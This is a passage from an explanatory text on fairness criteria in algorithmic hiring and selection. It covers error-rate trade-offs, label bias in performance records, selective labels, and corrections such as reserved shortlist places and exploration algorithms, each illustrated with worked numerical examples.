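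Hardt and colleagues prefer this criterion to equal selection rates because it always allows perfect prediction. A firm that could identify all 80 good applicants could hire exactly those people, whereas equal selection rates would make it turn some away or hire others who would fail. The criterion also puts the burden of poor predictions on the employer. If its model often overlooks good applicants from group B, the employer must lower the cut-off for that group and accept more bad hires, or collect better data.

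If each group has its own cut-off, two people with the same score can get different decisions. The criterion also doesn't govern the order of selection within a group. A firm could choose its 24 good hires from group B at random, or pass over an outstanding applicant for one who would barely succeed. Employers see only the work of the people they hire, so they have to estimate the true positive rate, perhaps from biased performance records.

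### Why three kinds of equality conflict

An employer might want three things to be equal across groups:

- the predictive value, which is the share of the people hired who succeed;
- the true positive rate;
- the false positive rate, which is the share of those who would fail who get hired anyway.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a short proof that this is impossible if the groups have different base rates and the predictions are imperfect. The base rate p is the share of a group who would succeed. Let v be the predictive value, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Among N applicants, the firm makes pNt good hires and (1 − p)Nf bad ones. The ratio of bad hires to good ones must equal (1 − v)/v, so

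f = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × t.

If v and t are the same in both groups, only the first factor can differ. It is larger in the group with the higher base rate, so that group also has the higher false positive rate. The groups can have equal v, t and false positive rates only if their base rates are equal or the firm makes no bad hires (leaving aside a firm that hires nobody who would succeed).

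If the true positive rate and the predictive value are both 80% in each group, the firm makes 40 good and 10 bad hires from group A, and 24 good and 6 bad hires from group B. It hires 10 of the 50 people in group A who would fail, or 20%, but only 6 of the 70 in group B, or about 9%. To raise the group B rate to 20%, it would have to hire 14 people who would fail, and then only 63% of its hires from that group would succeed.

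*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that the same problem arises for scores without a cut-off. Suppose the scores are calibrated probabilities, so that a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Suppose also that, in both groups, people who would succeed have an average score of x and people who would fail have an average score of y. Then p = px + (1 − p)y. Unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0), only one value of p satisfies this equation, so the groups must have the same base rate.

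These proofs followed a dispute about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. The program's maker replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data Chouldechova used, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a label that was equally accurate for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

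The conflict matters less in hiring. A false positive in a detention decision is someone who is jailed but would not have offended, while in hiring it is someone who gets a job and does it badly. It is hard to see why applicants from group B who would do the job badly should be owed a greater chance of being hired. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that an employer who gives up on equal false positive rates can in principle have equal true positive rates and equal predictive values, as in the example.

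Applying a single cut-off to a calibrated score doesn't guarantee equal performance across groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with two groups, whose base rates are 50% and 30%, and a cut-off of 0.5. The predictive values were fairly close, at 73% and 69%, but the true positive rates were 72% and 47%. If these were job applicants, more than half of the qualified applicants in the second group would be rejected.

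Equal error rates can also come from bad prediction. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gradually reduced the accuracy of the risk estimates for black defendants while keeping the cut-off fixed. The false positive rates became equal once those estimates were barely better than random. The rule would then select black defendants for detention almost at random rather than by risk.

### When one group is harder to measure

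Tests are often less reliable for one group than for another, although the discussion so far has assumed equal reliability. A recruiter may judge graduates of local universities well but have little idea what a foreign degree is worth. Aigner and Cain cite evidence that the SAT predicted college grades less reliably for black students than for white ones. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) models firms whose subjective impressions are less precise for minority applicants, while objective evidence is equally precise for everyone.

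Suppose merit has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in each of two groups. The typical error in a test score is 5 points for the first group and 10 for the second, which makes the reliabilities 0.8 and 0.5. The table shows what share of each group meets each cut-off.

| Cut-off | Precisely measured group | Noisily measured group |
|---|---|---|
| High: test score of 65 | 9% | 14% |
| High: predicted merit of 62 | 9% | 4% |
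| Low: test score of 35 | 91% | 86% |
| Low: predicted merit of 38 | 91% | 96% |

Noise spreads scores out, so the noisily measured group has more very high and very low scores. It gains from a high cut-off on the raw test score and loses from a low one. Ranking by predicted merit reverses this, because the formula pulls unreliable scores further towards the mean. To reach a predicted merit of 62, an applicant from the first group needs a test score of 65, but one from the second, noisily measured group needs 74. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proved that when noise is the only difference between the groups, both effects switch direction where the employer selects exactly half of the applicants.

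The raw cut-off of 65 treats applicants with equal test scores alike, but applicants with equal true merit have different chances of passing depending on their group. An applicant with a true merit of 70 has an 84% chance in the precisely measured group and a 69% chance in the other. For an applicant with a true merit of 55, the chances are 2% and 16%. The noisily measured group does well overall because more of its average applicants pass by chance, even though fewer of its best ones pass.

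Emelianov and colleagues show that an employer who ranks by raw scores can improve the average merit of the people it selects by requiring equal selection rates. In the example, the last person selected from the noisily measured group has a predicted merit of 57.5, compared with 62 for the last person selected from the other group, so the employer gains by taking fewer people from the noisily measured group and more from the other. If the noisily measured group is a minority, equal selection rates would reduce its share of those selected. In a two-stage process, where the employer learns the true merit of everyone on the shortlist, equal rates at the first stage help when the shortlist is barely longer than the number of posts or includes most applicants, but can do some harm when its length is in between.

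When an employer already ranks applicants by predicted merit, requiring equal selection rates across groups lowers the average merit of those selected. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues prove a limit on that loss in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (2021). They recommend that policymakers find out how an employer ranks applicants before imposing a requirement like the four-fifths rule.

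The average merit of the people selected can be misleading when an employer has a fixed cut-off but no fixed number of posts. Lu and Smits (2026), in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*, show that more noise can raise this average even though the employer loses more from its mistakes. If merit and errors both follow bell curves and the errors are unrelated to merit, this can happen only when the employer would select more than about 80% of applicants without any noise.

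These results also assume that applicants don't respond to the rule. Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau (2022), in *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates*, model applicants who can work to improve their merit. If the reward is large and effort is equally hard for both groups, the noisily measured group works harder and ends up over-represented, even though the employer ranks by predicted merit. In *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026), by contrast, applicants can spend resources to send better signals, and when both groups' signals are precise enough, the group with noisier signals has the lower approval rate. An employer would have to study its own applicants to learn which model fits.

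Rastogi and Joachims (2023), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, propose a remedy for shortlists when predictions are less certain for one group than for another. In their example, 12,000 people apply for 500 college places. Of the 10,000 majority applicants, a model gives 1,000 a 90% chance of being qualified and the rest a 1% chance. The model has little information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each a 10% chance. All these predictions are accurate on average. But if staff read applications in order of probability, they fill the class before they reach any minority applicants, and the applications of about 200 qualified people are never read.

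Equal-Opportunity Ranking ranks the applicants in each group by their predicted probability of being qualified, then merges the two lists. At each step, it adds the next person from whichever group keeps the shares of each group's qualified applicants selected so far as close as possible. This amounts to equalizing true positive rates, calculated from predictions. It also produces more information about the group for which the model's predictions are less accurate, which could improve later predictions.

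To find 500 qualified students with this method, staff would have to read about 1,300 applications instead of about 560. The method also assumes that they recognise a qualified applicant without error or bias once they read the file. If the college admitted 500 people straight from the merged list without reading their files, about 320 of them would be minority applicants with a one-in-ten chance of being qualified, and the college could expect about 190 qualified students instead of 450.

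## Performance records shaped by past discrimination

True positive rates, false positive rates and predictive values all compare an employer's decisions with a record of who did well. If the managers who wrote the record undervalued one group, a selection rule can pass fairness tests based on all three and still turn away qualified members of that group. Computer scientists use the term "label bias" for a systematic gap between recorded labels and true merit that differs between groups.

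### Fifty and thirty

Suppose a firm has records on 200 people, 100 from each of two groups. In each group, 50 people are qualified, but managers have recorded 20 of the second group's 50 qualified members as unqualified. The firm builds a model that predicts the records perfectly and selects everyone recorded as qualified, 50 people from the first group and 30 from the second.

| | First group, by the record | Second group, by the record | First group, in fact | Second group, in fact |
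|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 50 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| People selected | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| True positive rate | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Predictive value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The model has no faults when judged by the record. The conflict that Chouldechova proved doesn't arise, because it occurs only when predictions are imperfect. The ratio of selection rates is 30/50 = 0.6, which fails the four-fifths rule, but a validation study would support the firm because the model's scores match the managers' ratings exactly.

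More accurate prediction can't help, because it only brings the model closer to the record. The harm depends on the model's data. A perfect model needs data that set the 20 people apart, such as which manager they worked for. If the data show only qualification and group membership, the model gives qualified members of the first group a 100% chance of a good label and those of the second group a 60% chance. If the firm has 50 posts, the first group gets all of them. If the data don't show group membership either, all 100 qualified people get the same prediction, and the firm treats them equally.

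### Which guarantees fail

Marta belongs to the first group and Ines to the second. Both are qualified, but Ines is one of the 20 whom managers listed as unqualified. If the distance between applicants reflects true merit, the distance between Marta and Ines is 0, so the similarity condition requires equal chances. Marta's chance is 1 and Ines's is 0, which violates the condition. But if the firm calculates the distance from its record, they are the maximum distance apart, and the condition allows their chances to differ.

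The firm violates the equal-chances demand of meritocratic fairness in the case of Marta and Ines. It meets the ordering demand only because people in this example are either qualified or not, and it selects nobody unqualified. If merit came in degrees, the firm would violate the ordering demand too. For example, if managers took 10 points off everyone in the second group, someone in that group with a merit of 80 would have a recorded score of 70 and lose to someone in the first group with a merit of 75.

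A firm that learns by hiring can also satisfy Joseph and colleagues' order condition and still defeat its purpose. Suppose one random applicant from each group applies for every vacancy. Both groups have a true success rate of 50%, but the firm measures 50% for the first group and 30% for the second. At first it chooses between the applicants by lottery. Once it has hired somewhat more than 1,000 people from each group, the confidence intervals for the two rates no longer overlap, and it permanently stops hiring from the second group. The firm has kept to the promised 95% confidence level, and by its own measure it has never favoured a less qualified applicant.

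Learning a separate formula for each group, as in Joseph and colleagues' first model, can correct for a test that understates one group's ability. But the firm estimates each formula from recorded performance, so this method can't correct for bias in those records.

### Prejudiced ratings

Label bias has four main sources. Managers may rate people unfairly, firms may treat their own past decisions as labels, some workers may get less support than others, and firms see results only for the people they hire.

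Benson, Li and Shue (2022), in *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, studied 29,809 management-track employees at a large North American retail chain. Supervisors there rate each employee from 1 to 3 on past performance and on potential, a forecast of what the person could contribute. Women made up 56% of entry-level workers but only 14% of district managers.

According to Benson, Li and Shue's *Supplemental Appendix* (2025), the firm promoted 12.6% of men and 11.0% of women a year. On a three-point scale, women's performance ratings averaged 0.03 points higher than men's, and their potential ratings 0.08 points lower. These differences are small, but promotion was more closely tied to potential than to performance. Men with the highest potential rating had a promotion rate 18 percentage points above that of men with the lowest, compared with a difference of 11 percentage points for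 performance. Women's lower potential ratings accounted for 0.9 percentage points of the 1.6-point gap in promotion rates.

A year later, women had slightly higher performance ratings than men who had started with the same performance and potential ratings, yet the women's new potential ratings were still lower. This suggests that the potential ratings were unfair, because women's lower ratings did not correctly predict weaker work.

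Performance ratings are also a supervisor's opinion, so Benson and colleagues checked them against sales for 1,062 workers. Women sold about 10% more per hour relative to their targets than men and had higher performance ratings, but the same supervisors rated their potential 0.12 points lower. If the firm trained a hiring model on performance ratings, the labels would slightly favour women, whereas labels based on potential ratings or promotions would favour men.

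Benson and colleagues point to stereotyping and strategic retention as causes. In strategic retention, managers give high potential ratings to employees who might otherwise leave, and those employees are more often men. Retention seems to be the smaller cause, since supervisors' estimates of who might leave explain only 12–14% of the gap in potential ratings. Some women may also have turned down promotions, which the data don't record. But the gap remained among older workers, who are less likely to have young children, and for promotions that didn't require a move.

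The study covers one firm, and its women may not be typical of women in general. If women have to meet a higher standard for each promotion, those who reach a given level will be better on average than the men there. That would still be evidence of an unequal standard, but it wouldn't show that women make better managers. People with higher potential ratings also did better work the following year, but ratings that help predict performance can still be biased.

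Bias can also enter after performance is rated. Castilla's *Beyond hiring the best* describes an experiment in which people divided bonuses between a man and a woman with identical performance scores. Participants given neutral instructions awarded equal amounts on average, but those told to reward merit gave the man more. In a later experiment, people told to reward merit gave more to Brad than to José. So if a firm used bonuses as labels, the labels could be biased even if every performance score were accurate.

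### Past decisions used as labels

Many firms have no performance data on applicants, so they train a model to predict whom their recruiters would have chosen. The best-known case is a tool that Amazon started building in 2014. It gave applicants one to five stars (Dastin, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Reuters, 2018). It learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men (Recruiter, *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women*, 2018). *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (Goodman) reports that the tool marked down graduates of certain women's colleges and CVs that contained the word "women's". Amazon noticed the problem in 2015 and made the tool treat such terms as neutral, but it couldn't be sure that the tool wouldn't find other ways to discriminate, and had abandoned it by early 2017 (Privacy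 International, *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*).

Amazon's tool marked down the word "women's", and the usual explanation is that the company's past hiring was biased. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Islev, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) suggests another. If a smaller share of female than male applicants knew a certain programming language, and the tool had no data on who knew it, the word "women's" would help predict who lacked the skill. The tool would then mark the word down even if every past decision had been fair. A woman who did know the language would lose out under either explanation, but the two call for different remedies.

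Islev and colleagues also measured how much bias a model inherits from its labels. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated these scores as the truth. They then added about b points to each man's score and subtracted about b points from each woman's, for an average bias of 2b between the sexes. They trained a model on these altered scores and on text embeddings, which represent an applicant's documents as long lists of numbers. The model's inputs did not include gender, but gender could be identified almost perfectly from the embeddings.

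To test for bias, the researchers changed names, pronouns and similar cues to make each application look like a man's or a woman's. The average difference in the model's score was

gap with unaltered labels + 2b × g,

where g measures how much the cues change the probability that the applicant is a man. Here g was 0.91, so the model inherited nearly all of the bias. At b = 2.5, the formula gives men an advantage of about 3.9 points. When the researchers selected the top 20% by the model's score, almost no women remained, and the average true score of those selected fell as well.

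With unaltered labels, the model favoured women by 0.67 points. Adding fuller information about academic performance nearly eliminated this gap, which supports the idea that missing information alone can produce bias. The large effect of the altered labels depends partly on the simple form of bias the researchers added. Real recruiters may undervalue women in some roles but not others.

For most real hiring data, nobody knows what the unbiased labels would have been. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Fairness*, avoided this problem by using data from an audit study, an experiment with fictitious applicants. Economists had sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. The applicants had comparable skills and experience but differed in age. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones.

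Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict these callbacks. They applied a common remedy, rebalancing the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate, and the resulting models appeared fair when tested against the recorded callbacks. The résumés were equally good by design, so fair callback rates would have been equal. The researchers therefore estimated which decisions had depended on age and changed those labels until the rates matched. Measured against the corrected labels, these models had a disparity of about ten percentage points. The researchers can't be certain that they changed the right individual labels, but the audit design justifies equal rates overall.

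The measured gap can also move in the opposite direction from the true gap. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested programs that outline objects in pictures, using pictures for which the researchers had clean labels. When they corrupted more of the labels, the measured gap between groups shrank from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, while the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0. A firm that tried to close the measured gap could therefore widen the true one.

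More data on the undervalued group doesn't solve the problem either if the labels are still biased. In experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, researchers changed some of a disadvantaged group's good labels to bad ones, as in the 50-and-30 example. This harmed fairness considerably more than underrepresenting the group in the data.

### Unequal support

Sometimes the record is accurate, but people had unequal chances to do well. Suppose two salespeople each sell to one customer in ten. A manager puts one at the entrance, where she meets 100 customers a day, and the other at the back, where he meets 60. She makes ten sales a day and he makes six. The manager's opinion of them affected these totals by influencing where each one stood, even though it played no part in counting the sales. The retail chain reduced this problem by setting sales targets centrally for each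 location, month and shift.

Benson and colleagues cite research that women are more often asked to do service tasks that don't count towards promotion. They also cite evidence that some managers hold back good subordinates to keep them on their team, and that this lowers women's promotion rates more than men's. Castilla also points to mentoring, development assignments and contact with senior leaders, which help people show what they can do.

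Whether six sales is a biased label depends on where the firm will place new employees. If a new employee will work at the entrance, the label understates how well someone like the second salesperson would do. If the firm will keep putting people like him at the back, the prediction is accurate, but only because the firm makes it come true, as the staff's racism did in the widget factory. Worse schooling is a different problem because it can leave people less able to do the job, whatever support they get at work.

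### Outcomes that nobody sees

Computer scientists use the term "selective labels" when a firm sees results only for the people it hires. This makes some fairness tests meaningless. A true positive rate calculated only from the people hired is 100% for every group, because everyone in the calculation got a job. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that, for this measure and two others, having no gap between groups among accepted people doesn't guarantee that there is no gap among all applicants.

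Firms can fill in the missing results with predictions, but then errors in the predictions affect the measured gap. For the share of each group who are qualified, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

measured gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₂e₂),

where r is the share of a group that the firm rejects, and e is the average prediction for those people minus the truth.

Suppose no manager has ever misjudged anyone in the second group, but the firm has rejected 70 of its members, including 20 qualified people. It rejected 50 from the first group, none of them qualified. If the firm assumes that everyone it rejected was unqualified, e₁ is 0 and e₂ is −20/70. The true gap is zero, but the measured gap is

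0 − 0.7 × (−20/70) = 0.2.

The firm therefore records 50% of the first group and 30% of the second as qualified, just as it would if managers had written unfair ratings. It can't discover the mistake from its own records.

### Two assumptions about the record

Someone who sees only the 50 and the 30 has to decide how far to trust them. Friedler and colleagues describe two assumptions that people make, often without stating them:

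- "What you see is what you get" holds that the observed data reflect the relevant qualities. Formally, the distance between any two people in the data differs from their true distance by no more than a small amount, such as 0.01.
- "We're all equal" holds that the groups are alike in the relevant qualities. Formally, the Earthmover distance between the groups' true distributions is close to zero.

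The assumptions that a performance record is accurate and that groups are equally qualified can both be true if the record shows no gap between groups. If it shows a gap, the two assumptions contradict each other, as *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) points out. Both can also be false, because groups may really differ while the record exaggerates the difference.

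The firm can't tell from the data which is right. Let q be the true share of the second group who are qualified, and u the share of those qualified people who don't get a good label. If nobody unqualified gets a good label, the recorded share is q × (1 − u). The firm knows that this product is 30%, but it doesn't know q or u separately.

| True share qualified (q) | Share of them missed (u) | Recorded share | Which assumption is true |
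|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 30% | What you see is what you get |
| 40% | 25% | 30% | Neither |
| 50% | 40% | 30% | We're all equal |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | Neither |

With a million records, the firm could estimate the 30% very precisely but still couldn't choose a row. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives an example in which police arrest one group more often for the same crimes, and no one can tell from arrest records alone whether the groups reoffend equally often.

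Which rule looks fair depends on what we assume about the records. Friedler and colleagues show that treating people with similar records alike is fair if the data reflect the relevant qualities, but discriminates if the groups are equal and the record is biased. Forcing groups to have equal results is unfair in the first case but does not discriminate in the second. In Binns's example, the employer and the man who lost his interview disagree about which assumption is correct.

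Even if the firm makes the right assumption about the groups, it can't tell from that which individuals are qualified. Suppose it has 80 posts and hires 40 people from each group. From the first group, it takes 40 of the 50 people with good labels. From the second, it takes all 30 with good labels and picks 10 of the other 70 at random. If the record is accurate, those 10 are unqualified and displace 10 qualified people. If the groups are equal, about three of the 10 are qualified. The true positive rates are then 80% and about 66%, much closer than the 100% and 60% that result from hiring everyone with a good label. But the firm hires about 73 qualified people instead of 80, and most of the 20 whom managers misjudged still have no job.

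The firm needs evidence from outside the record to choose between the assumptions. An audit study provides such evidence by making the applicants equal from the start, but it tests employers' decisions, not how real applicants would perform. A second measure of performance, such as sales, can also help if it is fair. The retail chain's sales figures are evidence against its ratings of employees' potential only if the sales targets were equally hard for women and men.

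## Correcting biased measures of merit

An employer that suspects that its records or evaluators are biased can try to correct for the bias without knowing who was misjudged. Several corrections work well, but each only for a particular kind of bias.

### Equal true positive rates on mislabelled data

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that when training data are biased, requiring equal true positive rates can lead to the most accurate rule, even though people usually expect a fairness requirement to reduce accuracy. They consider data in which some of a group's successful people are missing, or in which managers have recorded some of them as failures.

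Suppose a firm has records on 200 people from group A and 100 from group B. In each group, half have a strong profile, such as high test marks. Of the people with strong profiles, 80% do well in the job, compared with 20% of the rest. But managers record half of group B's successes as failures.

| Applicants | Number | Successes in fact | Successes in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, strong profile | 100 | 80 | 80 |
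| Group A, weak profile | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Group B, strong profile | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Group B, weak profile | 50 | 10 | 5 |

The best rule selects everyone with a strong profile. But even group B applicants with strong profiles are recorded as failures more often than as successes, so a model trained only to match the record will reject all of group B.

Now suppose the model must have equal true positive rates, measured on the recorded labels. If it selects the strong profiles, it finds 80 of group A's 100 recorded successes and 20 of group B's 25, which is 80% in both groups. The rates match because managers missed the same share of successes among strong and weak profiles. If the model rejected all of group B, it would have to reject all of group A too and would get 125 labels wrong. It therefore selects the strong profiles, which gets only 75 wrong.

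Blum and Stangl's proof assumes that the best rule selects the same share of each group and makes errors at the same rate in both, which means the groups have equal base rates. Neither those errors nor the bias may depend on people's other features. Two inequalities must also hold. Let r be group B's share of the applicants, η the share of people the best rule misjudges, and ν the share of group B's successes that managers mislabel. Let β₊ and β₋ be the shares of group B's true successes and failures that remain in the data. Then

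(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

If the first inequality fails, the model matches the record best by rejecting everybody, and if the second fails, by selecting everybody. In the example, both hold as long as group B makes up less than three quarters of the applicants. If r is at most a third and η is below a quarter, they hold for any amount of bias. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extended the result to cases where the best rule's error rate varies from person to person but stays below a limit.

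Similar corrections work against fewer kinds of bias. If the firm also required equal false positive rates, it would exclude the best rule, because group B's mislabelled successes look like bad hires. In the firm's records, the best rule has a false positive rate of 20% in group A and 40% in group B. The firm could instead give group B's recorded successes more weight, until they make up the same share of their group as in group A. Blum and Stangl show that this works when successes are missing or mislabelled, but can fail when managers mislabel successes and some of group B's failures are missing too. The missing failures can make group B's recorded success rate match group A's, so reweighting changes nothing.

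Requiring equal true positive rates does not correct the bias when it depends on features available to the model. In the 50-and-30 example, the features identified the 20 people managers had misjudged, so the model could reject all 20 and still meet the requirement on the recorded data. The correction also needs a separate rule for each group, and US law bars employers from using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

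### Reserving a place on the shortlist

Since 2002, the US National Football League has required teams hiring a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. Many companies have copied this "Rooney Rule". Its critics worry that it puts weaker candidates on the shortlist. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, worked out the conditions under which this happens.

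In their model, a committee judges majority candidates correctly but divides every minority candidate's merit by a constant, β. Suppose β is 1.5, the shortlist has two places, and the best majority candidates have merit 100 and 70. If the best minority candidate has merit 90, the committee sees 60 and leaves her out. Reserving a place for a minority candidate puts her on the shortlist and raises its total merit from 170 to 190. But if her merit is 60, the reserved place lowers the total from 170 to 160.

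Whether the gains outweigh the losses on average depends on the size of the bias, the number of minority applicants and the spread of merit. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that merit follows the same power law in both groups. Under a power law, a few people are far better than everyone else, just as a few scientists have far more citations than the rest. The chance that someone's merit is at least t is t^−(1+δ), so a smaller δ means more extreme differences.

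The calculation is simplest when the bias is so strong that the committee ranks every majority applicant above every minority applicant. Let α be the number of minority applicants for each majority applicant. In a large pool, if the best majority applicant has an average merit of 100, the second best averages 100 × δ/(1 + δ), and the best minority applicant averages 100 × α^(1/(1+δ)). With δ = 1, the second-best majority applicant averages 50 and the best minority applicant averages 100√α.

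| Minority applicants per 100 majority applicants | Average merit of the best minority candidate | Shortlist total without a reserved place | Shortlist total with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 70 | 150 | 170 |
| 25 | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| 9 | 30 | 150 | 130 |

The reserved place is less likely to help when the bias is milder. It changes the shortlist only when the committee would otherwise have passed over every minority candidate, and a mildly biased committee is often right to prefer the majority candidate. By Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula with δ = 1, the reserved place raises average merit only if β is above about 1.85 when the groups are equally large, or above about 2.9 when there are half as many minority applicants as majority applicants. If merit instead has an upper limit, as percentile ranks do, a reserved place on a shortlist of two helps at any level of bias, provided that the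 groups are equally large and there are enough applicants.

All of this assumes that merit has the same distribution in both groups. If the committee isn't biased, a reserved place can only lower the merit of the shortlist. The model also assumes that the committee divides every minority candidate's merit by the same factor, so it can still recognise the best one. A committee that undervalues some minority candidates more than others might give the reserved place to the wrong person.

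Reserving places could reduce the committee's own bias or help preserve it. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) cites evidence that exposure to other groups can reduce implicit bias, so a panel might become fairer as it sees how these candidates perform. But Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that if the reserved places go to weaker candidates, the experience could make stereotypes harder to get rid of.

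### Minimum shares in a ranking

Recruiters often see a ranked list before anyone draws up a shortlist. Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2020), in *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, extend the idea to these lists by requiring a minimum share of the undervalued group in the top k places, for every k. If merit has the same distribution in both groups, the right minimum is the undervalued group's share of the applicants, so the employer can set it without knowing how large the bias is.

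Suppose a firm selects 100 people from 300 men and 300 women, whose merit is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its evaluators halve every woman's score. No woman can then score above 0.5, but about 150 men do, so the firm selects the best 100 men, whose average merit is about 0.83. If women must make up half of every part of the ranking, the firm selects the best 50 men and the best 50 women, and their average merit is about 0.92, roughly what it would be if the firm knew everyone's true merit.

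Celis and colleagues also ran simulations based on the scores of 384,977 people who took the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology in 2009. They treated the scores as true merit and had a hypothetical employer undervalue the women. Requiring a minimum share of women, up to their share of applicants, improved the ranking. When the employer wasn't biased, the requirement did little harm unless it was very strict.

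Another simulation raised women's exam scores until their average, originally 21, matched the men's average of 31, on the assumption that the exam understated women's ability. With these adjusted scores, requiring between 11% and 19.4% of admitted students to be women increased the average merit of those admitted. But if the exam was accurate, the same requirement would have lowered it.

### Trying applicants whose merit is unknown

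A reserved place helps when evaluators undervalue applicants they have evidence about, but a firm that has never hired people like a certain applicant lacks that evidence. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) tested a remedy on applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They compared the recruiters' choices of whom to interview with those of two algorithms. One chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The other used UCB, which ranks people by the top of their plausible range, so it favoured applicants it was less certain about. Both updated their predictions as results came in.

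| Who chose the interviewees | Share of interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Prediction only | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploration (UCB) | 27% | 24.3% |

The company knew the results only for people it had interviewed, so Li and colleagues estimated the algorithms' results by giving extra weight to interviewed applicants who resembled those the algorithms would have chosen. These estimates are accurate only if recruiters saw nothing relevant that the data lacked. That seems plausible, because the recruiters worked mostly from the same résumés and hadn't met the applicants.

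The researchers could also check this assumption because the company had assigned applicants to recruiters at random. If recruiters notice something useful that isn't in the data, strict recruiters should choose better applicants than lenient ones, but they didn't. Among applicants who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter, those with high UCB scores were more likely to be hired and also more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

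When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the exploring algorithm still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did. It also chose better applicants than the prediction-only algorithm did when it had to meet group quotas.

Exploration corrects for missing outcomes but not for biased ones. Here the outcome was whether the company hired someone, so if its interviewers undervalued Black applicants, interviewing more Black applicants would add biased labels. For a small number of employees, Li and colleagues could compare the algorithms' scores with later performance ratings and promotions. The scores matched these better than the scores from a model that imitated the recruiters. This is encouraging, but the supervisors who gave the ratings may also have been biased.

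### Fairness for the people nobody hired

Valdrighi and colleagues show why equal results among accepted people can hide a gap among all applicants, and they propose a method called SELLF to reduce that gap over time. SELLF fills in the missing outcomes of rejected people with predictions. To estimate how wrong the predictions are, it gives more weight to accepted people who resemble the rejected ones. It then penalises a selection rule for a gap between groups in the completed data, and for separating accepted and rejected people so sharply that data on the accepted people reveal little about the rejected ones.

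For example, the share of people who are qualified might differ between groups by at most 0.025 in the completed data. If prediction errors can distort that gap by at most another 0.025, the true gap can't exceed 0.05.

In a simulation of lending, a method that only maximised the lender's gain produced a gap in true positive rates of 0.38. SELLF reduced this gap to 0.03, but the lender gained about 60% less. In a simulation of admission to a course that prepares pupils for Brazil's national exam, SELLF reduced the gap in the share of qualified pupils only from 0.15 to 0.12. A comparison method with access to everyone's true outcome did no better, because admissions had limited influence on who became qualified.

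SELLF's guarantee requires that anyone it might reject had some chance of acceptance at an earlier stage, so an employer would sometimes have to hire people it expected to do badly. A firm might not have to take the biggest risks, because a version that always rejected applicants with less than a 25% chance of acceptance still had a gap of 0.05 in the lending simulation.

### Exploring against the order condition

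Exploration conflicts with a rule against favouring applicants who appear less qualified. Suppose Hana's predicted chance of success is 30%, with a plausible range of 28–32%. Omar's is 25%, but his range is 15–35% because the firm has seen few people like him. Hana ranks first on predicted chance alone, but an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm favours Omar because the top of his range is higher. The order condition of Joseph and colleagues requires giving them equal chances of selection because their ranges overlap.

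The case for choosing Omar is that the firm will judge similar people better in future. But Hana is passed over, and she may never benefit from what the firm learns. An employer can reduce this conflict by exploring at the interview stage, where it usually has more places to give and a mistake does less harm than a bad hire. It could also draw lots between Hana and Omar. The firm would still learn something about people like Omar, though more slowly, and Hana would have an equal chance.

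### The orchestra auditions

Employers can also try to prevent bias by hiding who the applicants are. This assumes that knowing an applicant's identity biases evaluators and that whatever they can still see or hear is a fair measure of merit. Orchestras fit these assumptions well because musicians audition by doing the job.

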